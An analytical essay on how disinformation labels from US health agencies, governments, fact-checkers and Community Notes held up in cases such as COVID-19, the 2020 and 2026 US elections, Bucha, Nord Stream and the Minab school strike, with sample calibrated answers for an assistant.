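An assistant that deferred to US health agencies would have been right about ivermectin, overconfident about transmission, and wrong about autism from November 2025. But deference could have worked better if the assistant had followed the agencies' technical documents instead of their slogans. A CDC study gave the 90% figure on the day the agency's director said vaccinated people did not carry the virus. The NIH panel called the evidence on ivermectin insufficient while others were already calling the drug useless. Even "Proximal Origin" conceded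 that more data could shift the balance between hypotheses.

This doesn't justify deference in the autism case, where the CDC put the error on its own reference page. There was also no single official position to adopt, because other pages on the CDC and FDA websites still said that studies showed no link, as Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) notes. An assistant told to follow both health authorities and fact-checkers would have faced another conflict by August 2026, when *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) called several of the health secretary's own claims about autism and vaccination false, misleading or baseless.

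Deferring only to a sound process would have caught the problem with the CDC's reversal, which the agency made without new research or its own scientists' involvement. An assistant could have noticed both facts without evaluating any trials. The same check would have raised doubts about the Lancet letter because of Daszak's interests. It would not have helped much with Walensky's remark, in which a qualified official carelessly described a sound study.

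Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for advice, and that some are writing their own. In CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, the vaccine scientist Paul Offit asks why anyone should trust the agency, which is now a reasonable question on vaccine safety. But an assistant shouldn't discard everything the CDC publishes, because a political decision about one page is much weaker evidence about the reliability of its measles case counts. An assistant should estimate the CDC's reliability separately for each kind of claim, and revise that estimate when the people or procedures behind the claim change.

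### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People who distrust disinformation labels usually cite the labeling of the lab-leak theory. That case is a fair example of overconfidence, but it is weak evidence of how often labels are wrong, because people remember it for having gone badly. They rarely write about the many posts on microchips that platforms correctly removed.

Judging issuers by famous cases can greatly overstate how often they are wrong. Suppose issuers label 1,000 claims and get 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%. If half of the mistakes become famous but only 1% of the correct labels do, the public hears about 15 mistakes and roughly 10 correct labels. Someone who judges by those cases will conclude that issuers are wrong 60% of the time.

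Other biases make issuers look more accurate than they are. When a platform removes a true post, the evidence disappears with the post and the author may give up, so some mistakes never come to light. Issuers also choose which successes to publicise. The cases above are not a random sample either, since each illustrates a different way a label can hold up or fail. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to draw labels at random from an issuer's full records, including posts it removed, and have people who disagree politically check them against later evidence.

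An assistant would need to adjust even that figure before using it, because users mostly ask about the harder cases. In those cases, an issuer's overall record would make a label look too reliable, and the famous failures would make it look less reliable than it is. A better guide is how the issuer did at a similar stage of the evidence, such as in its first verdicts on other new diseases.

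## How the labels held up: elections and wars

Labels on elections and wars are usually harder to check than labels on medicines. Researchers publish most large drug trials, but intelligence services seldom publish intercepted messages. Whoever issues the label may be an army in the war or an ally of a candidate. The first reports of a missile strike may consist of a phone video and statements from two hostile governments. Vote counts are a partial exception, because officials keep the ballots and losing candidates can go to court.

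### Fraud in the 2020 US election

Early on 4 November 2020, with millions of votes uncounted, Donald Trump said that he had won and that a fraud was under way. Twitter put "disputed" labels on many posts that made such claims. In December YouTube began removing new videos that said widespread fraud had changed the result.

When Trump first spoke, the main thing his supporters could point to was his shrinking lead in several states. Election experts had predicted this. Democrats were more likely to vote by post that year, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin did not let officials start processing postal ballots before election day. A calibrated answer that morning would have been cautious about the winner and sceptical about the fraud:

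> Nobody has won yet, because several states are still counting. Trump's lead is shrinking mainly because those states are counting postal ballots late, and more Democrats voted by post. There is no evidence so far of fraud large enough to change the result. Recounts and courts can test specific allegations.

By mid-December 2020, an assistant could have been almost certain that Biden had won. His margins in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin totaled about 43,000 votes, and Trump needed to reverse all three just to tie in the Electoral College. Georgia counted its five million ballots three times, once by hand, and Biden won each count. Trump's campaign paid for recounts in Wisconsin's two largest counties, which added 87 votes to Biden's lead. William Barr, Trump's attorney general, said that the Justice Department had not found fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome.

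Judges dismissed some of the lawsuits on technical grounds without looking at the evidence, as Trump's supporters often object, but many others got a hearing on the merits. In 2022 eight prominent conservatives, including three former federal appeals judges, reviewed all 64 cases. Courts had dismissed 20 before a hearing on the merits, the plaintiffs had withdrawn 14, and the remaining 30 had received such a hearing. Trump's side won one case, which involved far too few votes to change the result.

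Republican state senators in Arizona commissioned a review of the ballots in Maricopa County. It increased Biden's lead by 360 votes and found no evidence of fraud, as News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) notes. The Associated Press searched six disputed states for every potential case of voter fraud and found fewer than 475, while Biden's combined margin in those states was about 311,000 votes.

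The label held up, though some officials claimed more than they could support. In November 2020 a group of federal and state election officials called the election "the most secure in American history" but gave little evidence for the comparison. In the same statement, they said there was no evidence that any voting system had deleted, lost or changed votes. An assistant should repeat the claim about voting systems and leave out the comparison with past elections.

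### The 2026 midterms

Trump made similar claims after Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Schneid's *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (2026) reports that he seemed to accept the results at first. On 9 November he asked whether anybody really believed the election was "honest", and complained about inaccurate polls, large "dumps" of early votes and voting machines. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026), calls the claims baseless and says he did not name the machines or give any specific evidence.

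Polls can miss for many ordinary reasons, and early votes arrive in large batches because counties often report them together. The reaction of Trump's own party is also informative. Klawans (2026), in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, reports that most Republicans did not question the results, although they had just lost and had every reason to complain. A calibrated answer on 9 November might have been:

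> There is no evidence that fraud decided the midterms. The president has not identified any specific ballots or machines. States are still checking and certifying their results, so local errors may emerge, but errors large enough to change the overall outcome are very unlikely.

On 4 December, Crosscheck's *Trump's 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026) said that courts and auditors had found no irregularities. That would be surprising in any national election, since officials nearly always find a few small mistakes. The article also has no named author. An assistant should look for the audits before repeating the claim.

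### Hunter Biden's laptop

On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had apparently left at a repair shop in Delaware. Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, had given the newspaper a copy of the laptop's hard drive. Facebook limited the story's spread while it waited for fact-checkers. Twitter blocked links to it under a rule against hacked material. It lifted the block within two days but kept the Post locked out of its account until the end of the month.

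Five days after the story appeared, 51 former intelligence officials wrote in a public letter that it had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and did "not have evidence of Russian involvement". They were stating a suspicion based on experience, but Politico's headline presented this as a finding of "Russian disinfo", and Biden cited the letter in a debate as if the officials had concluded that the accusations were a Russian plant.

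The suspicion was reasonable, because Russian military hackers had stolen and leaked Democrats' emails in 2016, and US intelligence officials had warned in August 2020 that Russia was working against Biden. But there was also evidence against it. The Post had published a subpoena showing that the FBI had taken the laptop in 2019, and Biden's campaign did not say the emails were forged. John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, said no intelligence supported the Russian theory. Ratcliffe was an ally of Trump, so an assistant should have discounted his word as well.

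A calibrated answer on 20 October might have been:

> Nobody has shown that Russia was behind the laptop story, and the former officials who suspect it say they have no evidence. The chance of a foreign role is perhaps one in five. The emails are more likely genuine than not, but independent experts have not yet examined the drive. Even genuine emails would not by themselves prove that Joe Biden did anything wrong.

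By the end of October, a security researcher had verified the digital signature on one of the most important emails. In 2022, two experts working for The Washington Post authenticated nearly 22,000 emails on a copy of the laptop's drive. They could not verify most of the drive's contents, partly because so many people had handled it. Federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. No evidence of a Russian role has emerged.

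Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised the letter, later told Congress that a call from Antony Blinken, then an adviser to Biden's campaign, had prompted it. He also said he had wanted to help Biden win. Blinken denied asking for the letter. The call was not public in 2020, but readers could have found out then that several signatories openly supported Biden.

### Romania's annulled election

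Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. On 4 December the president released intelligence summaries that described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving some 25,000 accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote. The summaries also described undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, which it had validated earlier that week.

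The agencies wrote that the methods resembled those of a state and that Russia was targeting Romania, but they published no evidence that Russia had run the TikTok campaign. Later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, then in government. The party denied that it had meant to promote Georgescu.

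"Russia stole the election" combines several claims. There is good evidence of a coordinated and partly hidden campaign. It is plausible that Russia directed it, but the public evidence for that is much thinner. Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders cannot verify it. In September 2025 prosecutors described a large Russian influence operation and charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, though he denies wrongdoing.

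On the day of the annulment, an assistant could have said:

Somebody ran a coordinated and partly hidden TikTok campaign for Georgescu. Russia may well have supported it, but the released documents do not prove that. Nobody knows whether he would have come first without the campaign. Romanians disagree about whether a court should cancel an election on this evidence, which is a question of law and values.

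### Bucha

Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, around 30 March 2022. Within days journalists photographed bodies in its streets, some with their hands tied. On 3 April Russia's Defence Ministry called the pictures a Ukrainian "provocation" and said that no resident had suffered violence while its troops held the town. Ukraine and its allies called Russia's denial disinformation.

The Russian account was unusually easy to test because it included dates. If Ukraine had staged the scene, the bodies would have appeared after Russian troops left. On 4 April The New York Times published an analysis of satellite images that showed objects resembling bodies on Yablunska Street from about 11 March, when Russia controlled it. Their positions matched those of bodies in a video filmed from a car in early April. The images came from Maxar, an American company that sells to the US government,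 but anyone could compare them with the video.

Forensic teams recovered more than 400 bodies in and around Bucha, and most showed signs of violent death. By December the UN human rights office had documented the unlawful killing of 73 civilians in the town and was checking reports of another 105.

Even before the satellite images appeared, a calibrated assistant would have leaned strongly against the Russian account:

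> Russian troops very probably killed many of these people. Reporters from several countries have seen the bodies, and residents describe shootings during the occupation. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia, but it would struggle to fake this many deaths in front of so many witnesses. Satellite images from March could show when the bodies first appeared.

A day later the assistant could have called the staging claim false.

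### The Nord Stream pipelines

Explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany on 26 September 2022. The Journal (2022) reported that Western allies mainly suspected Russia. Russia blamed the United States, citing Biden's earlier remark that Nord Stream 2 would be finished if Russia invaded Ukraine. A White House spokeswoman said Russia has a long history of spreading disinformation and "is doing it again here". Klepper (2022), in *Tucker Carlson repeats baseless Russian talking point*, called the accusation against the United States a baseless conspiracy theory, but noted that NATO suspected sabotage and had not named a suspect.

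NATO's position was the best calibrated of these. An assistant could have followed it on 30 September 2022:

> Somebody almost certainly sabotaged the pipelines, but there is no public evidence of who did it. Russia is one suspect, but the chance that it was responsible is no more than 50%. Ukraine and several other countries also had motives. Russia has not produced evidence for its claim that the United States was responsible.

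The public argument was mostly about Russia and the United States, but the main suspects are now Ukrainian. BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, sets out the evidence for keeping a former Ukrainian officer, Serhii K., in custody. A crew with forged papers had sailed a rented yacht, the *Andromeda*, to the area. The man who rented it had insisted on a boat without automatic tracking. Witnesses saw people unload diving equipment afterwards, and investigators found traces of the same two military explosives on board and on metal from the blast sites. An expert matched K.'s photograph to the one in a crew member's forged passport.

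The court considered it highly probable that a foreign state had directed the attack, but it was deciding only whether there was strong suspicion. K.'s lawyers had themselves argued that a state was behind the attack, because that might have given him immunity. *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (Ford, 2026) reports that in July 2026 prosecutors said K. had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities. K. denies involvement. *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian government also denies involvement and that its prosecutor general proposed a joint investigation with Germany.

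K.'s trial opened on 14 October 2026, and *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026), an AFP report, describes him as the first person tried for the attack. Two weeks later the court refused to end the case early, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). An assistant should now say that a Ukrainian team probably blew up the pipelines, and express less confidence about who gave the order.

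The White House was right that Russia had no good evidence against the United States. Its label was not evidence that Russia was guilty, though people could easily take it that way. Some Western officials had reason to suspect Ukraine from the start. In June 2023 The Washington Post reported that, three months before the explosions, a European intelligence service had told the CIA of a Ukrainian plan to attack the Nord Stream pipelines. An assistant weighing only public evidence in 2022 could not have known this, which is a good reason to leave some probability for suspects nobody has yet named.

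### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an explosion destroyed much of a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. The governments' early statements conflicted:

| Who | When | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's foreign ministry | 28 February | The United States and Israel had hit the school |
| US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American strikes | By 2 March | It was looking into reports of civilian harm |
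| Israel | Early March | It was investigating, and one military official knew of no Israeli strike in the area |
| President Trump | 7 March | "It was done by Iran" |

Social media users were quicker to give an answer. One post saying that Iran had confessed to hitting the school by mistake reached 5.6 million views in about a day. Ramirez Uribe (2026) rated the claim false on 2 March in *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls’ school*, because no Iranian official or state outlet had said so. New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* reports that the supposed confession came from a Telegram channel that supports Iran's former monarchy. A photograph of a supposed Iranian misfire was also false evidence. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab’s school* traced it to Zanjan, more than 1,300 kilometres from the school.

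Ramirez Uribe's label was good because it was narrow. She rejected the confession and said it was still unclear who had fired the missile. False evidence also circulated on the other side. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that a widely shared picture of the victims' burial was AI-generated, but made clear that the strike itself had reportedly happened. An assistant that treats a fake picture as proof of a fake event would have wrongly concluded that the Minab strike never happened.

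On 2 March a calibrated answer might have been:

> A US or Israeli strike is the most likely explanation, because both countries were bombing Iran that day. Neither has confirmed it, and an Iranian misfire remains possible. Iran has not confessed, despite claims on X that it has. Iranian officials report more than 100 deaths, but nobody independent has been able to check that figure.

The evidence improved within a week. FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026) describes a video that an Iranian news agency published on 8 March, showing a missile hitting the area beside the school. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that the missile looked like a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. Trump replied that Iran "also has some Tomahawks", but there is no evidence that it does. By then an assistant should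 have said that the United States was very probably responsible.

Reuters had already reported, citing anonymous American officials, that military investigators also believed the United States was likely responsible. A White House spokeswoman responded that the investigation had reached no conclusions and that it was "both irresponsible and false for anyone to claim otherwise". Investigators can believe something is likely before they reach a conclusion, so the claim the White House called false was stronger than the one Reuters made.

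On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States had hit the school after relying on outdated information. Officials still could not explain why nobody had double-checked the information. Julia Frankel of the Associated Press writes in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) that the number of munitions that hit the school remains unknown and that no complete list of the dead exists. She blames a lack of information from the Pentagon and Iran's politicisation of the attack. Trump told reporters in late June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not "think it was us".

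Lawmakers say CENTCOM has had a version of the investigative report since April, according to a CNN article carried by KEYT. They demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the Pentagon still had not published its findings by 26 November.

Assistants can add to the confusion in the first days of a war. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking major chatbots about claims it was about to fact-check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots said pictures came from Iran or Israel when they did not. The count doesn't show how often chatbots make errors, but it is a good reason for an assistant to state low confidence about images from a war that has just begun.

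### How much to believe an interested party

An army's denial is weak evidence if the army would have denied the strike even if it were responsible. In an invented example, an army denies 95% of the strikes it did not carry out and 80% of those it did. If there was a 50% chance that it was responsible for a strike, its denial lowers that chance only to 46%. The same army admits to 15% of its own strikes and mistakenly admits to 1% of strikes by others, so an admission would raise the chance from 50% to 94%.

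Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve much more weight than statements that serve it. American officials who said that their own forces had probably hit the school were more informative than Trump's denial or Iran's accusation, even though readers could not check who they were. Germany is one of Ukraine's main military backers, which makes it less likely that German prosecutors accused Ukraine for political convenience.

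An interested party can still be right, and it can help others check its claims by giving specific reasons. On the day of the Minab strike, another missile reportedly hit a sports hall and homes in the Iranian city of Lamerd. On 31 March, CENTCOM (2026) called accusations against US forces "false". It said US forces had launched no strikes within 30 miles of Lamerd on the day of the attack, and that the missile in a video looked twice as long as the American missile reporters had named. CENTCOM thought the missile in the video resembled an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile.

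Outsiders cannot check the first claim without military records, but they can examine the video. According to an article collected by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, several weapons experts said distinctive features of the Hoveyzeh were missing from the footage. That counts against CENTCOM's identification, though it doesn't show the missile was American. An assistant should tell users that CENTCOM denies the strike, that experts dispute its reading of the video, and that the records that might settle this are secret.

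A government may withhold a report because it is embarrassing or because publishing it would expose a source. The assistant can compare what the government releases quickly with what it holds back. If it releases satellite images within days when they clear its own forces but withholds a report on deaths at a school for months, the delay is some evidence that the report is embarrassing. It is not strong evidence, because investigations of civilian deaths are often slow.

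### When the law defines what is false

In some countries, the government's view of what is false has legal force. On 4 March 2022, eight days after invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces, with up to 15 years in prison in the gravest cases. Prosecutors are supposed to prove that a statement was false and that the speaker knew it, but Russian courts have generally treated the Defence Ministry's account as the truth. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years under this law for discussing the killings in Bucha on a YouTube livestream. The evidence against the state's account of those killings was overwhelming.

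Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), in force since October 2019, is much milder. If a minister considers a statement of fact false and believes it is in the public interest to act, the minister can order its author or a platform to display a correction. The author can usually leave the original up beside it. Ministers can also order removal, and ignoring an order or knowingly spreading harmful falsehoods is a crime. The law doesn't cover opinions. People can appeal to the High Court, but they must first ask the minister to reconsider.

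Ministers using POFMA may be correcting their own critics. The law also counts a statement as false if it is wholly or partly misleading, so a correction can reflect a dispute about emphasis. But a minister often has better data than the critic, and a correction notice usually includes reasons that an assistant can check, so it is sometimes good evidence even though it comes from an interested party.

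A company whose assistant operates in such a country may have to obey the law, but the assistant doesn't have to adopt the government's verdict. In December 2024 Singapore ordered Bloomberg to post a correction to an article about sales of expensive houses. Bloomberg posted it and said it stood by its reporting. An assistant could likewise show the notice, say that the law requires it, and then give its own assessment.

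Russian authorities prosecute people for giving the accurate answer about the Bucha killings. A company that cannot legally let its assistant give that answer could have it say that local law prevents it from discussing the subject. This fails the user, but it is better than telling them that Ukraine staged the killings. Where the assistant can answer, it should warn users in Russia that they could go to prison for repeating its answer. The company may need to vary these warnings and refusals by country, but it has no good reason to vary the assistant's estimate of what happened.

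## Whether fact-checkers and crowds agree across party lines

Many labels on elections and wars come from governments with a stake in the answer, so opponents of those governments have an obvious reason to doubt the labels. Independent fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary users usually have less at stake. Both sides have more reason to trust labels from fact-checkers and crowds if different fact-checkers reach the same verdict on a claim, and if Republicans and Democrats can also agree on that verdict.

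### Fact-checkers compared with one another

In a study published in 2018, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared fact-checks of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race, using 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from The Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, according to the *Matching claims appendix* by Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023). The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site, reports that the two fact-checkers gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of the 77, or 64%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. That implies they would have matched about 31% of the time if each had assigned its usual mix of ratings at random. They agreed more often on obvious truths and falsehoods than on claims in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

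A larger study, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), reached a much more favourable result. The researchers took 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site that began by checking rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their software found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of these, or 70%. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed:

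| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "miscaptioned" and "satire" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| The sites checked at different times, and Snopes found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

In one typical pair of ratings, Snopes and PolitiFact both rejected the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because office budgets had gone up. The two sites contradicted each other only once, over a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes thought he meant immigrants, and PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American.

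### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers compared different kinds of claims. Candidates choose their words carefully and often make half-true claims, whereas Snopes and PolitiFact also check viral rumours that are plainly false. Lim's sample of candidates' statements is probably closer to the claims that people dispute with an AI assistant.

Measured agreement also depends on how a study treats rating scales. PolitiFact's editor told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that an early draft of Lim's study matched the two scales too rigidly. Michelle Amazeen, who found that fact-checkers were consistent on political advertisements from 2008 and 2012, had merged every degree of inaccuracy into one category. But merging explains only a small part of the rise in agreement in the larger study, by Lee and colleagues. Combining "false" with "mostly false" and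 "true" with "mostly true" raised agreement only from 70% to 74%. It rose to almost 100% because they judged that the remaining differences were not real contradictions. That judgement seems right for the pay rise, but on a politically disputed claim, the two sides may disagree about which part to focus on.

The figure of one contradiction in 749 is also uncertain. When the researchers tested their software on Lim's data, about a quarter of the pairs it matched were different claims. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be mismatches. The researchers found 57, but they read only the pairs with different ratings. Some of the 521 agreements may therefore be pairs in which the two sites rated different claims false.

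Fact-checkers do not always work independently. In April 2021 Snopes said it was unproven that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the claim false, in an article that cited Snopes. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement between fact-checkers is weaker evidence when they read each other's work.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post on statements Donald Trump made during his first term. PolitiFact rated 513 of them half true or worse, and 77% of those also appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading statements. Of the 64 that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared there. The two organisations agreed less about how bad a falsehood was, with a correlation of 0.45 between their severity ratings. For example,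 the Post gave its worst rating to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false when they both check it. That is probably correct for clear cases. But the Post left statements it considered true out of its database, so we can't tell whether it skipped the 23% of statements missing from it or checked them and found nothing wrong.

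Uscinski and colleagues object that fact-checkers who agree may share a bias, and none of these studies rules this out. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. More agreement among fact-checkers won't change these people's minds, but evidence from a politically mixed group might.

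### Politically balanced crowds

Allen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could do the work of fact-checkers. Facebook gave them 207 articles that its systems had flagged for checking, often because they were widely shared or looked misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each person the headline and opening sentences of 20 articles. Half also saw the publisher's name.

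The three professional fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 9%. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. The Washington Stand fairly cites the 49% as evidence of low agreement, although Facebook's systems had already flagged these articles as suspicious.

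When crowds of eight people, with equal numbers from each side, rated articles with the publisher's name visible, their average score had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. This was not significantly different from the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. With 22 people, the crowd's correlation rose to 0.66, which was significantly higher than the one between fact-checkers.

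This doesn't mean that 22 laypeople beat a professional, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is steadier, and so easier to match, than any one fact-checker's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. The crowd came close to that, which is still impressive for people who had read only a few lines.

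Crowds did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. A crowd of 26 rated a true article above one that was not true at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time when the fact-checkers disagreed. Articles with contested labels are more likely to be ones that divide fact-checkers. Participants also judged how plausible an article sounded without researching it, and a layperson's sense of what is plausible may be of very little use when the subject is a new virus.

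A balanced average can also hide a split. If every Democrat gives an article the top score and every Republican gives it the bottom one, the average is in the middle, just as it would be if everyone were unsure. Someone who wants a label that both sides accept has to measure agreement between them directly.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors to Community Notes on X rate each other's notes as helpful or not, and a note appears publicly under a post only if it scores well with people who usually disagree with each other. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta has since ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States, and its *Community Notes* page describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

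Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the original algorithm, which they developed at Twitter. It treats each rating as a number, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and predicts it like this:

predicted rating = general constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general constant captures how generous raters are overall, and the rater term captures how generous a particular rater is. The viewpoint numbers capture taste. The predicted rating goes up when the rater's and the note's viewpoint numbers have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down when the signs differ. The algorithm isn't given anyone's party affiliation. It infers the viewpoints from who has liked which notes, and *Community Notes by X* describes the resulting scale as running roughly from left to right.

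The note term is the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint can't explain. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings but penalizes large values, and the penalty on the constant and the two separate terms is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible and only the rest to the note. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its term was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful if its term was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stayed hidden with the status "needs more ratings".

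Suppose the general constant is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (so their terms are 0), left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −0.8 and right-leaning raters have one of +0.8. Three notes each receive 20 ratings:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share helpful | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.30 | No |
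| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0.30 | No |
| C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.50 | Yes |

For note A, the algorithm can predict the required 1 for the left and 0 for the right by giving the note a viewpoint of −0.625. Multiplying this by the raters' viewpoints adds 0.5 for the left and subtracts 0.5 for the right. A note term of 0.3 then gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The penalty would change these figures only slightly. Note B gets the same note term, because extra votes from the side that already likes a note don't raise it. Note C has fewer supporters than note A but is shown because its supporters come from both sides.

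Wojcik and colleagues used surveys of Twitter users to test the notes the algorithm selected. In April 2022, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, Republicans found the algorithm's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Democrats about 3 points more. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The surveys measured whether notes persuaded people, not whether the notes were true.

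### Slow notes, missing notes and shared errors

Community Notes often appear after most people have seen the post. In public comments published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue said its analysis had found the notes too slow. In November 2025, X responded to such criticism by announcing a trial of a new way to score notes.

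Most proposed notes are never published. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) covers 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, of which only 19,569 (9%) reached helpful status. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and 13 reached it. Many of the rejected notes were probably bad, but a correct note also fails if one side refuses to accept it. An assistant can therefore treat a published note as useful evidence but should infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

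Organised groups can interfere with the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached helpful status within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account whose post the note was attached to, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note down, and the note lost its status about a day later. Notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in, so this doesn't prove the campaign worked. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and one other.

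To guard against bad raters, the 2022 version of the algorithm ignored contributors whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. Together with a check on the quality of contributors' own notes, this excluded roughly half of all raters. Some of them were presumably careless or malicious, but the filters may also have removed people who were right when most others were wrong.

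Even sincere agreement between the parties does not guarantee truth. In early 2003 most Republicans and most Democrats believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A note saying that it had none would probably not have been shown, and one saying that it did might well have been. Conversely, if many Republican raters believe that fraud decided the 2020 election, an accurate note may not appear on the posts that need one. Agreement across parties is good evidence that a note is not merely partisan, which makes it useful to an assistant trying to reach sceptical users, and perhaps to developers as a training signal. The assistant still needs to check the sources the note cites.

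### Equal standards and unequal outcomes

One party may receive more disinformation labels than the other, no matter who applies them. Conservatives have long cited this imbalance as evidence of bias. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* that a neutral rule can produce the same imbalance.

Researchers studied 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had posted a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The researchers then looked at which news sites each group had linked to before the election. To avoid relying on fact-checkers, they asked a balanced group of 970 Republicans and Democrats which sites were trustworthy. By those ratings, the typical Trump supporter in the sample had shared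 four times as many links to low-quality sites as the typical Biden supporter. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the gap remained when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings. These raters trusted the New York Post, so they were not simply marking down the conservative press.

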